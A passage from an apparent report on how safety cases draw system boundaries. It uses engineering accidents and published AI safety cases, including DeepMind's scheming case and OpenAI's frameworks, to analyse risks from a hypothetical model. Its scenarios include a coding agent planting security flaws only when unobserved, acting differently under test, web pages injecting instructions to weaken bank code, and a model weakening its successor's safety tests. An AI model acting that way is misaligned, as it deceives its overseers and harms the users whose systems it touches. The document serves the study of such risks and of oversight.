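Passing conditions upward does not guarantee that somebody will analyse the whole system. In *Risk and Safety in Engineering Processes*, a doctoral thesis based partly on work at London Underground, Lucic (2010) found that almost all of the railways' existing methods had been developed to support approvals of specific products or very simple systems. Even together, they did not provide a coherent analysis of a modern railway with its software, hardware and staff. Lucic built a framework for such an analysis, and London Underground adopted it across its upgrade programme. He judged the trial very successful, though he was assessing his own method.

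### Modules and the contracts between them

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. Boxes hold claims, evidence and context, and arrows show which claims support others. A diagram for an aircraft could have thousands of boxes, so the GSN Community Standard, which the Assurance Case Working Group maintains, lets engineers divide the diagram into modules.

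Each module contains the argument for one part of the system. A module can use a claim supported in another module, which is called an "away goal" in GSN. When one module relies on a claim and another supports only a similar one, a contract module records why the similar claim is sufficient. If engineers later replace a part, they check its contracts first. If the new module still supports the claims that other modules rely on, the engineers can leave most of the argument unchanged.

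Aldermoor could put Alder's filter in one module of the safety case and its API product in another. The product module would rely on the claim that the filter blocks requests for help with hacking. The contract between the modules should then record which languages Aldermoor tested and how persistent the attackers in those tests were, because matching wording in the two modules proves very little. A contract also covers only the dependencies people have noticed, so it could miss that Alder helped write the filter's code.

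### A contract for a coding agent

Suppose a software firm called Birchline builds a coding agent on Alder 1.0 and sells it to banks. Barrett and colleagues found in the RobotCorp trial that it is hard to reuse a supplier's safety case written for a different setting, so Aldermoor and Birchline write a contract for this setting. The only threat they consider is that Alder deliberately plants a security flaw in a bank's software.

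Aldermoor has run Alder on 3,000 coding tasks, giving it a text editor and a program for running tests but no internet access. Specialists examined every result and found no planted flaws. If each task had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a planted flaw, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Aldermoor can therefore promise, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 for tasks like these. The firms agree on five terms.

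| Term | Who promises it | Who checks, and how | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The API serves Alder 1.0 and no other version | Aldermoor | Birchline's software reads the version number on every reply | The agent can no longer merge code |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 changes contain a planted flaw | Aldermoor | An outside assessor repeats a sample of the tests | Aldermoor warns every customer, and Birchline stops merging |
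| The agent has an editor and a test program, with no internet access | Birchline | An automatic check each time the agent starts | Aldermoor's promise about flaws lapses |
| A person reads every change before it is merged | Birchline | Birchline slips known flaws into the queue each month and counts how many reviewers catch | Changes wait until a reviewer is free |
| Each firm reports a suspected planted flaw within a day | Both | The outside assessor compares both firms' incident logs | Either firm may suspend the service |

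Šljivo and colleagues would call the promise about the version strong, because it holds for every customer, and the promise about planted flaws weak, because it depends on the tools.

Birchline can now make its own argument to the banks. It expects to merge 10,000 changes a year, so Aldermoor's promise allows up to 10 planted flaws a year. If reviewers catch 90% of them, at most one a year gets through on average. Each bank can then decide whether that is too many.

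Suppose reviewers get busy and approve half of the changes without reading them. Up to five flaws a year then pass unread, and reviewers miss another half a flaw in the changes they do read, for a total of up to 5.5. Alder has not changed, and Aldermoor has kept its side of the contract. Birchline will notice only if it actually plants test flaws every month, which is why the contract specifies a check for each promise.

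In May, Birchline wants to give the agent a web browser. That breaks the third term, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies. The true rate might be the same or fifty times higher, since a web page could contain instructions telling the agent to weaken the bank's code. Birchline can:

- leave the browser out;
- wrap it, so that the agent can open only a fixed list of documentation pages, and ask Aldermoor to confirm that its tests cover this;
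- pay Aldermoor to repeat the 3,000 tasks with a browser;
- change to a model whose supplier has already tested one.

Birchline can't simply keep the old figure and mention the browser in a footnote.

Some conditions are outside both firms' control. For example, a bank might switch off human review to save time. Birchline should treat review as an application condition, as a rail supplier would, and require each bank to show who will do the review before the bank turns the agent on.

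The contract has weaknesses that better wording can't fix. The promise about flaws assumes that Birchline's tasks resemble Aldermoor's tests and that Alder behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. It also assumes that the tests ran as intended, but engineers sometimes misconfigure test environments. The specialists may have missed flaws, and a model that can plant a flaw too subtle for them to find would pass all 3,000 tasks.

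### Starting from losses

Contracts help with interactions that someone has already identified and written down. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding others. In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that traditional methods divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the results. This works if the components operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together and have no feedback loops between them, but software and people seldom meet those conditions.

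Accidents can therefore happen without any component failing. In one of the handbook's examples, a US Navy pilot followed a test plan that called for aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The software was designed to switch to a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

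STPA has four steps, which Birchline could apply to its agent as follows:

1. Define the losses, and the system states that could lead to them. One loss is the theft of a bank's customer records. The dangerous state is that flawed code is running on the bank's computers.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give instructions to whom and what information comes back. Bank managers set deadlines for engineers, engineers approve or reject the agent's changes, and the agent edits the code. Aldermoor also belongs in the drawing, because it can alter the agent by updating Alder.
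3. Look for unsafe control actions. Someone may fail to give a necessary instruction, give a harmful one, give it at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long. An engineer might approve a change before the tests finish.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. Perhaps the engineer approves a flawed change because the only description of it is a summary that the agent wrote.

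The fourth step revealed a problem that neither firm's tests would. The engineers rely on information from the system they are supposed to check, even if Alder writes good summaries and they read them carefully. Birchline can fix this by having separate software describe each change. The analysis also widened the boundary beyond the agent to include the people who supervise it and the managers who hurry them.

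Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods did, and many more, at lower cost. But finding more causes doesn't prove that fewer accidents follow. In a study of systems that keep a car in the centre of its lane, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, combined STPA with two older methods within the ISO 26262 process and arrived at five safety goals for the vehicle.

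Interactions are hardest to find in a system of systems, in which each part has its own owner and purpose. Leveson and Thomas describe how an anti-theft device in rental cars once brought Washington state's ferries to a standstill. The device disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as parked cars do on a ferry, so the rental cars were immobilised and blocked the decks until tow trucks came. A hazard analysis of the car would have had to consider travel by ferry to find this problem.

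A convoy of trucks that brake together by radio raises the same difficulty, though here the interaction is deliberate. A study for NHTSA listed the hazards of two such designs, rated those hazards with the method from ISO 26262 and separately analyzed the intended function. Analysts of such a system have to start from losses that the owners share, such as a collision between two firms' trucks. They can then trace what happens when a truck joins, leaves, loses its radio or runs newer software than the truck ahead. Someone also needs the authority to act on the findings. The truck owners might agree on a convoy operator to do this, but ferry companies don't approve the anti-theft devices in the cars they carry.

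### Ariane 501 and the missing trajectory

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. The unit's design, particularly its software, was nearly the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

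One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that staff could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed grew too large for the 16 bits allotted to it in the navigation unit's software. The unit treated this as a fault and shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation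 that had not happened.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow but protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they had to limit the computer's workload and thought those values were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. That was true of the speed-related value on Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier was not required to check the value for the new rocket. The code also didn't explain why the three variables were unprotected, which made the decision hard for an outside reviewer to find.

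Testing did not reveal the mistake. The supplier tested the unit rigorously but never with the new trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model in place of the unit, partly because the engineers considered the real one already fully qualified. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it.

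The Board recommended putting trajectory data in specifications, making every restriction on a piece of equipment explicit, including as much real equipment as possible in system tests, and assuming that software is faulty until engineers can show otherwise. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA accepted all the recommendations and promised an exchange that matches the two halves of an assumption/guarantee contract: suppliers would report how their equipment behaves, including when it fails, and the system's designers would tell suppliers how they planned to use it in flight.

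### Fukushima and the single-reactor study

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors on one site. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off its outside power and a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had assumed a tsunami would reach at most about 6 metres. Three reactors melted down over the following days.

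Nuclear engineers usually estimated risk one reactor at a time. Such estimates can be correct for each reactor but miss how the reactors' risks are related. Suppose single-reactor studies correctly find that each of six reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a given year. The chance that three or more melt down in the same year is about 1 in 50 billion if the risk comes entirely from independent faults, but 1 in 10,000 if it comes entirely from a flood that would make all six melt down.

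The reactors also affected one another. An explosion at unit 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to help neighbouring units. Hydrogen from unit 3 travelled through shared pipework into the unit 4 building and exploded there, although unit 4's reactor contained no fuel. The connection between units 5 and 6 helped, because a surviving generator at unit 6 powered both, and neither melted down.

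In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the operators were not fully prepared for several reactors losing power and cooling together. TEPCO's guidelines for severe accidents did not cover that combination, and staff had not trained for it. Under the agency's revised design requirements of 2016, designers must consider hazards that strike several or all of a site's reactors at once. The US nuclear regulator had already ordered plants in March 2012 to prepare enough emergency equipment for every reactor on a site.

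All of Alder's customers run copies of one model, so a jailbreak that works on one will probably work on the rest. A separate risk estimate for each customer would leave out the risk of many being jailbroken at once, just as the single-reactor study leaves out accidents that affect several reactors at once.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false reading. New software called MCAS relied on that single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

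Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but had not simulated the failed sensor that might cause the movement.

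That was the boundary error. In a real aircraft, the failed sensor also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to interpret all of this at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed. The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail surface, and landed safely. Boeing's assumption was therefore true of some pilots some of the time, which is not enough for a safety argument that depends on it.

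The assumption became more important during development, when Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speed. Indonesia's accident investigators also found that the pilots' manuals contained no guidance on MCAS, so the crews didn't know about the system they were supposed to counteract.

The Safety Board recommended that assessments that rely on pilots responding quickly account for every alert the pilots might face. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the aviation regulator about any system that can alter a flight path without the crew's command. Birchline's contract contains an assumption much like Boeing's, since its figure of one flaw a year depends on engineers reading carefully. Birchline should measure their performance during a busy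 week, with the usual alerts and interruptions.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Inquiries start from a failure, so we cannot use these three to estimate how often narrow boundaries cause accidents. Firms routinely reuse components safely, and nobody investigates those cases. Each accident also had several causes. Ariane 501 might have survived if the unit had continued to send its best estimates after the error, and placing the generators higher might have prevented the Fukushima accident. The inquiries do establish that experienced organisations can miss a boundary error. The Ariane Board praised the programme's engineering and the completeness of its documents, and the programme's reviewers had caught thousands of other problems.

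Ariane 5's planned trajectory was available before the launch, and someone could have added it to the specification. Aldermoor has no equivalent document to add because use is open-ended. Contracts for particular products, such as Birchline's, reduce this problem only for the customers who sign them.

Contracts also work best when designs are stable, and Lee and colleagues observed that the designs of AI systems are not. An assumption such as "Alder cannot recognise a test" can become false with no visible change in the product, so the parties need to keep testing it after they sign the contract.

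The comparison is weakest for deliberate attacks. BSI states that EN 50129 does not specify cybersecurity requirements, and ISO 26262 concentrates on malfunctions. An attacker who learns that Aldermoor tested its filter in English will try other languages. Alder itself could be the adversary if it planted flaws only when it judged that nobody would look. Traditional component contracts were not designed for a component that might try to get round the checks. Aldermoor would therefore need different evidence, such as tests in which specialists train a model to cheat and see whether the reviewers catch it.

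Railways also differ in having a duty holder responsible for the whole system and a regulator who can refuse to let trains run until the specific application case is complete. Most firms that build on a frontier model through an API need no one's approval to launch their product. Birchline and Aldermoor can copy the railways' lists of conditions, but neither firm has to finish the list unless the banks insist on seeing it.

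## What published AI safety cases include and leave out

The safety cases that AI researchers have published show how far they have got with such lists. Four documents are useful to compare: a template for any developer to fill in, a short worked example, one about the real model Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google DeepMind, and one about RobotCorp, the fictional robotics firm.

### A template for hacking risk

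Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The template names no model or version, because the developer is meant to supply them. The argument works down from a broad claim to test scores:

1. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. For familiar kinds of attack, it lists the easiest ways the model could help, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical person with no hacking experience might use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
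3. It chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack. These are usually "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
4. It runs the tests and shows that the model does not raise this attacker to the next level of skill, which the template calls a "cybersecurity apprentice".

If the expected attacker is highly skilled, testers should give the model tools such as a web browser, build scaffolds for it, fine-tune it on relevant data and continue until further effort brings little improvement. This puts scaffolds and fine-tuning inside the boundary without discussing customers. If the best version the testers can build still fails, an ordinary customer's version probably would too. Goemans and colleagues point out that this reasoning could fail because a government may hold a private collection of software vulnerabilities better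 than any data the testers have. They suggest setting the capability threshold low enough to leave a margin.

The template lists much of what it leaves out. It leaves biological weapons and loss of control to other safety cases, along with the claim that individually acceptable risks are also acceptable together. Aldermoor's five separate cases went wrong on that last claim.

Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer promises to monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues leave it to the developer to specify whether the model is released through an API or as open weights, but a developer could not take an open-weights model offline. They also mention the objection that monitoring might not catch harm from open models in time, but don't answer it.

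The template is now partly out of date. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately fail a test. By August 2026, Barrett and colleagues were citing an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as a display of stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and ability to use that knowledge.

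### A worked example with a margin

Buhl and colleagues include a sample scope in their paper on safety cases. The system is a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use through an API. An AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts a member of staff.

The sample scope leaves a margin for a year of expected progress in scaffolds and prompting, and for additional training that uses more than 10% of the pretraining compute. Once improvements use up this margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

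A margin has the advantage of applying no matter who makes the improvement. If Aldermoor adopted one for Alder, a customer's better scaffold and Aldermoor's own upgrade would both use up part of it. However, it is hard to know how much is left. Aldermoor can count the computation it spends on training, but it has to find and test its customers' scaffolds to learn how good they have become. Buhl and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

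### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their safety case on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes its two-part argument. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have basic situational awareness. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, so it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

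DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the situational awareness tests, Gemini ran as an agent on a Linux computer with access to configuration files and sometimes to its own code. The reviewers found that nine of these eleven tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so they counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacks the specific behaviours DeepMind tested and weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

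Part of the difference comes from the system boundary. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a realistic internal deployment with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the scaffold, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools, the access rules and the monitors. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests assessed only one component, the language model.

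The other components can supply what the model lacks. Suppose Alder fails a test in which it must identify its project and the servers it can reach. In daily use, Aldermoor's engineers put the project's name and a list of servers in Alder's instructions, and a memory file carries both from one session to the next. The test result was accurate, but the deployed system has the information Alder could not work out itself.

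Some threats don't require stealth or situational awareness. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer's coding agent changes the settings of a live service along with its code. A colleague approves the change after reading a plausible summary, and the new settings take down Google Cloud for airlines and payment companies. The reviewers consider this moderately plausible without additional safeguards. DeepMind's argument doesn't address it because the agent isn't scheming.

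The reviewers support this point with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software release in August 2012 sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost it over $460 million. That loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, so Knight Capital is not quite the counter-example they need. The CrowdStrike failure is a better one because its estimated cost was $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

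DeepMind's main claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y". DeepMind never replaced these placeholders with a particular model and setting, so the claim's scope is harder to identify.

DeepMind also extended the case to Gemini's "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable criterion for when the case would stop applying. The reviewers object that DeepMind will spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities that stealth depends on, such as planning and understanding what other people believe, because these abilities make a model more useful. They also describe how one version could contribute to harm that occurs under another. For instance, a model that helps maintain the company's safety tests in March might weaken one, and a more capable successor might pass that test in August. A reviewer who looked for harm only within each version's own period could miss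 the connection.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, but they held it to the standard for a deployment decision. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. DeepMind had identified many of the objections itself. The reviewers say the closest work to theirs is by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, including a pilot report from summer 2025 and the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

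### The boundaries side by side

The table compares the four documents on the five boundary choices. "Included" means that the case offers an argument or a test. "Excluded" means that the writers mention the matter but don't argue it, or leave it to another case. "Assumed" means that they rely on a claim about it that they don't test. The DeepMind entries follow the reviewers' account.

| Safety case | Internal deployment | Fine-tuning access | Scaffolds | Open-weight derivatives | Later versions |
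|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking template, Goemans and colleagues | Not mentioned | Included: testers fine-tune the model | Included: testers add tools and scaffolds | Excluded: an unanswered objection | Not mentioned |
| Worked example, Buhl and colleagues | Not mentioned | Included, within a margin for further training | Included, within a margin | Not mentioned | Included, until the margin runs out |
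| DeepMind's scheming case | Included, but not defined | Not mentioned | Assumed: results for the model apply to the whole system | Not mentioned | Assumed, for four months |
| RobotCorp's coding agent, Barrett and colleagues | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included: RobotCorp's own scaffold | Not mentioned | Included, once revalidated |

Nine of the twenty entries are "not mentioned", and only one is "excluded". Some of these omissions are harmless. RobotCorp did not build Gemini and does not have its weights, so it has no reason to discuss Google's internal use of the model or altered copies of it.

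"Not mentioned" is usually the worst entry for a reader. Suppose a hospital software firm wants to fine-tune Alder and consults Aldermoor's safety case. If the case includes fine-tuning, the firm can examine the tests. If the case excludes it, the firm knows it needs another argument before it starts. If the case assumes that customers will train Alder only on harmless data, the firm can at least check its own data. But if the case doesn't mention fine-tuning, the firm may conclude that it covers every variant of Alder, while Aldermoor's board takes it to cover only the original. Neither has an obvious reason to ask. Nobody outside Aldermoor can tell whether the company considered fine-tuning and dismissed it or never thought of it.

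Reviewers also have to fill in what a safety case omits. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had to construct their own model of the system and their own definition of severe harm before they could assess the argument. They say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Barrett and colleagues later compared RobotCorp's much stricter limit of $10 million with the reviewers' guess of $1 billion for severe harm.

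### How RobotCorp's boundary changed

The RobotCorp trial is the most detailed of the four examples, because Barrett and colleagues recorded how the boundary changed as they wrote. They were testing a method for showing whether a decision-maker understands a safety case well enough to rely on it. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the trial for 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and the method's developer. The four played two roles, the expert who writes the case and the manager who has to act on it.

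The people proposing the method role-played this trial themselves, and one of them had also led the review of DeepMind's case. They gathered no evidence about RobotCorp's new controls, and nobody took the tests they devised to check the manager's understanding. The trial is therefore useful for the boundary problems the team ran into, but it cannot show that the finished case would keep anyone safe.

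The method requires a description of the "system-in-context", which sets out the system's boundary and how the system can change while the safety claim applies. For RobotCorp, the boundary includes the configured agent but not the base model.

RobotCorp's chief executive originally wanted to use Gemini throughout the company. DeepMind's case could not support this, so the team restricted the plan to a coding agent for the product development team, but it still could not make the case as first framed. Two further changes solved the problem:

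- The team widened the system to include the software development process, the way the company learns from experience, and the robots and their surroundings. This let the case count controls that have nothing to do with the model. A physical limit on a robot's output, for example, can protect people even if the agent writes bad code.
- The team made the decision smaller. Instead of deciding whether to deploy the agent, the manager would decide whether to keep paying for the controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need.

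RobotCorp also excluded some uses of the agent. The agent isn't supposed to have permissions over the safety case or the review and decision processes, so that it can't influence the judgement of its own safety. The team admitted that this was so far only a policy, with no technical barrier, and that forbidden use might go unnoticed.

### Three-quarters of the risk in other cases

RobotCorp's main claim is that the chance of the coding agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team divided the permitted risk by cause:

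- Human malice gets 1 in 20,000. The argument for this part is left to a separate case about misuse.
- The agent's honest mistakes get 1 in 40,000, which is also left to a separate case.
- Scheming by the agent gets 1 in 40,000, and this is the only part that the team argued in the RobotCorp case.

These add up to 1 in 10,000, so three-quarters of the permitted risk depends on cases outside the project. The team openly gives each exclusion a share of the risk and names the case that should cover it, which most entries in the table do not do. But nobody can accept the main claim until the other two cases exist and show that their risks stay within their shares.

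The part that the team did develop also contains an error. Scheming could cause harm through the code in the robots or through the agent's actions on RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances. The team had not yet divided the allowance for scheming, 2.5 in 100,000, between these routes, but it let the robot code use all of it. If the other route carried a risk of even 1 in 100,000, the total would be 3.5 in 100,000. This would be easy to correct in a draft, but only someone responsible for the total is likely to notice this kind of mistake. The team also acknowledged a more basic problem, that it had not derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything.

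To find missing threats, Barrett and colleagues compared their case with guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority on disloyal employees. They found they had not considered whether the agent might influence RobotCorp's staff or help an outsider gain access to the firm's data. They had also paid little attention to leaks of commercial secrets. The threat from an outsider belongs in the separate misuse case, but the team said that in a real project the omission might mean it had focused on the wrong threats. The guidance was useful because its writers worked in another field and did not share the team's assumptions about where the system ended.

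### Claims that RobotCorp inherited

RobotCorp's safety case originally included an assumption taken from DeepMind, that a company's oversight would work as well on an AI system as on human employees. The team withdrew it because no measurement could show whether it was right.

The team instead proposed measuring what share of deliberately planted harmful changes RobotCorp's checks would catch. The imagined attacker writes code at least as well as the firm's best reviewer, and the checks must not raise more false alarms than the developers can handle. This removed four of the ten recorded objections to the oversight argument, because those four all assumed that a human reviewer has to outperform the agent.

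The new claim is better because it could turn out to be false, but it has no target figure or results yet. The team also kept DeepMind's inability argument in the case as additional support, even though they described it elsewhere as flawed. They acknowledged the inconsistency and planned to remove the argument from the next version.

### Growth during the three months

If the model version, scaffold or permissions change, the agent cannot merge code until RobotCorp has repeated its checks. The team member playing the manager noticed that the agent could become more capable without triggering this rule, as it builds up context and grows familiar with the code and its reviewers. For example, its memory might be empty when RobotCorp tests it in the first week and hold 400 pages of notes by the tenth, but nobody would repeat the tests because the version, scaffold and permissions would be the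 same. RobotCorp could treat the contents of the memory as part of the configuration, or it could test the agent every few weeks even if nothing appears to have changed.

The claim's three-month period also doesn't match the definition of harm, which covers the lifetime of RobotCorp's products. Code that the agent wrote in its second week might run in a factory robot for ten years, and suspending the agent would not remove it. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent has been scheming, it must audit every product that contains the agent's work and recall products that fail. The team was unsure whether audits and recalls would work on a large scale and recorded a residual risk.

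### The component case that nobody supplies

Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, and that frontier AI developers do not currently provide one. An inability argument that made no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to customers. An argument that the model is aligned, and so would not cause harm in any setting, would also help, but the team knew of no such case. Each customer must therefore design its own controls and prove that they work. The RobotCorp team took 12 weeks to do this in outline only.

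The team wants developers to supply each model with the assumptions of use behind any safety claim, an account of how the model can fail or be attacked, and test results tied to an identified configuration. Listing the assumptions would help with many of the omissions in the table, because developers would have to decide whether to include fine-tuned copies and new scaffolds.

The conclusion rests on the team's knowledge of the field and on one attempt to reuse one published case, not on a survey of developers. A developer may also hesitate to publish its model's weaknesses because attackers could read about them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that the developer could state publicly that the confidential evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument, then show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. A customer such as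 RobotCorp would still not see the evidence, but it would know which of its questions somebody had answered.

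## What company policies and laws require developers to assess

Company policy and the law limit Aldermoor's choice of what its safety case covers, because they require some assessments but not others. If Aldermoor assesses only what these rules require, its safety case will omit any threats the rules omit.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that new laws increasingly build those frameworks into their reporting requirements. A regulator may therefore judge a company against a system boundary that the company drew itself.

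### Two frameworks at OpenAI

OpenAI has two frameworks with different boundaries. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU law. When announcing the second, OpenAI (2026) described the first as the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond what the law requires.

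The legal framework defines harm more broadly than the Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a criminal used a model to attack a port, killing 200 people and causing $3 billion of damage, the attack would meet only the legal framework's definition. The legal framework also covers manipulation, such as election interference, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other company policies.

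OpenAI's legal framework is narrower for internal use, where it covers only some cases in which a model circumvents oversight. It might not cover an employee who uses an unfiltered model to plan an attack, because the model could help without evading any oversight. California's law is broader. It requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight, so circumvention is one example of what they must cover. Other passages in OpenAI's framework are broader too, and its general definition of risk mentions the development and use of models as well as their deployment. But the framework doesn't make clear whether a particular internal threat is in scope.

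The Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. OpenAI's examples are:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents for internal use only;
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
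- an update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

Most of these entries are conditional. An update comes into scope if its capability gain is unexpectedly large, but someone has to measure the gain to know. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides doubtful cases.

Under a footnote, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes, compresses or distils from a model below the first threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capability has risen significantly. Under a rule like this, Aldermoor could train Alder on its engineers' bug reports to make it better at fixing code, and the new version would keep the old version's result. A security specialist might realise that practice at finding bugs is also practice at hacking, but the team doing the training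 might not, and would then have no reason to ask for new tests.

The framework is stronger on scaffolds. OpenAI says its tests should use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could extract. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because scaffolds keep improving.

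### Safeguards before release or during development

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

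The requirements at High vary with the type of capability:

| A High model could | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon | Before external deployment | Not listed |
| Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| Serve as a capable research engineer for every OpenAI researcher | Not listed | Not listed |

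All three also require security controls. The last row is odd because a model that speeds up AI research will do much of its work inside the company, where it might tamper with its successor. The framework partly addresses this. If a model is High in any category and can also carry out long sequences of harmful actions without human direction, OpenAI's listed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

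These reports are the closest thing in the framework to a safety case. Each lists the ways severe harm could occur in a particular deployment, matches them with safeguards, gives evidence that the safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI says its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment. But it objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, which makes the framework a weak commitment. OpenAI plans to set a target for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't set any in advance. A monitor that catches 60% of dangerous actions and one that catches 99% could both satisfy the framework if the company's leaders judged the remaining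 risk acceptable.

Another company's behaviour can also change the requirements. If a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts, find that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

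In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and had not yet written safeguard standards for them. Its framework from that month required it to halt development of any Critical model until it had written those standards, and OpenAI expected to revise the framework before it reached that point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to extend the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. Two weeks later, on September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for hacking, and linked to the April 2025 framework.

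In its August post, OpenAI reported that it had paused some training for two weeks, tightened isolation for work involving Astra, and still had many tasks on hold. But the framework contained no published Critical standard that outsiders could use to check these measures. The company's later training guidelines and stage reviews extend assessment to work done before release.

### What the EU counts as placing a model on the market

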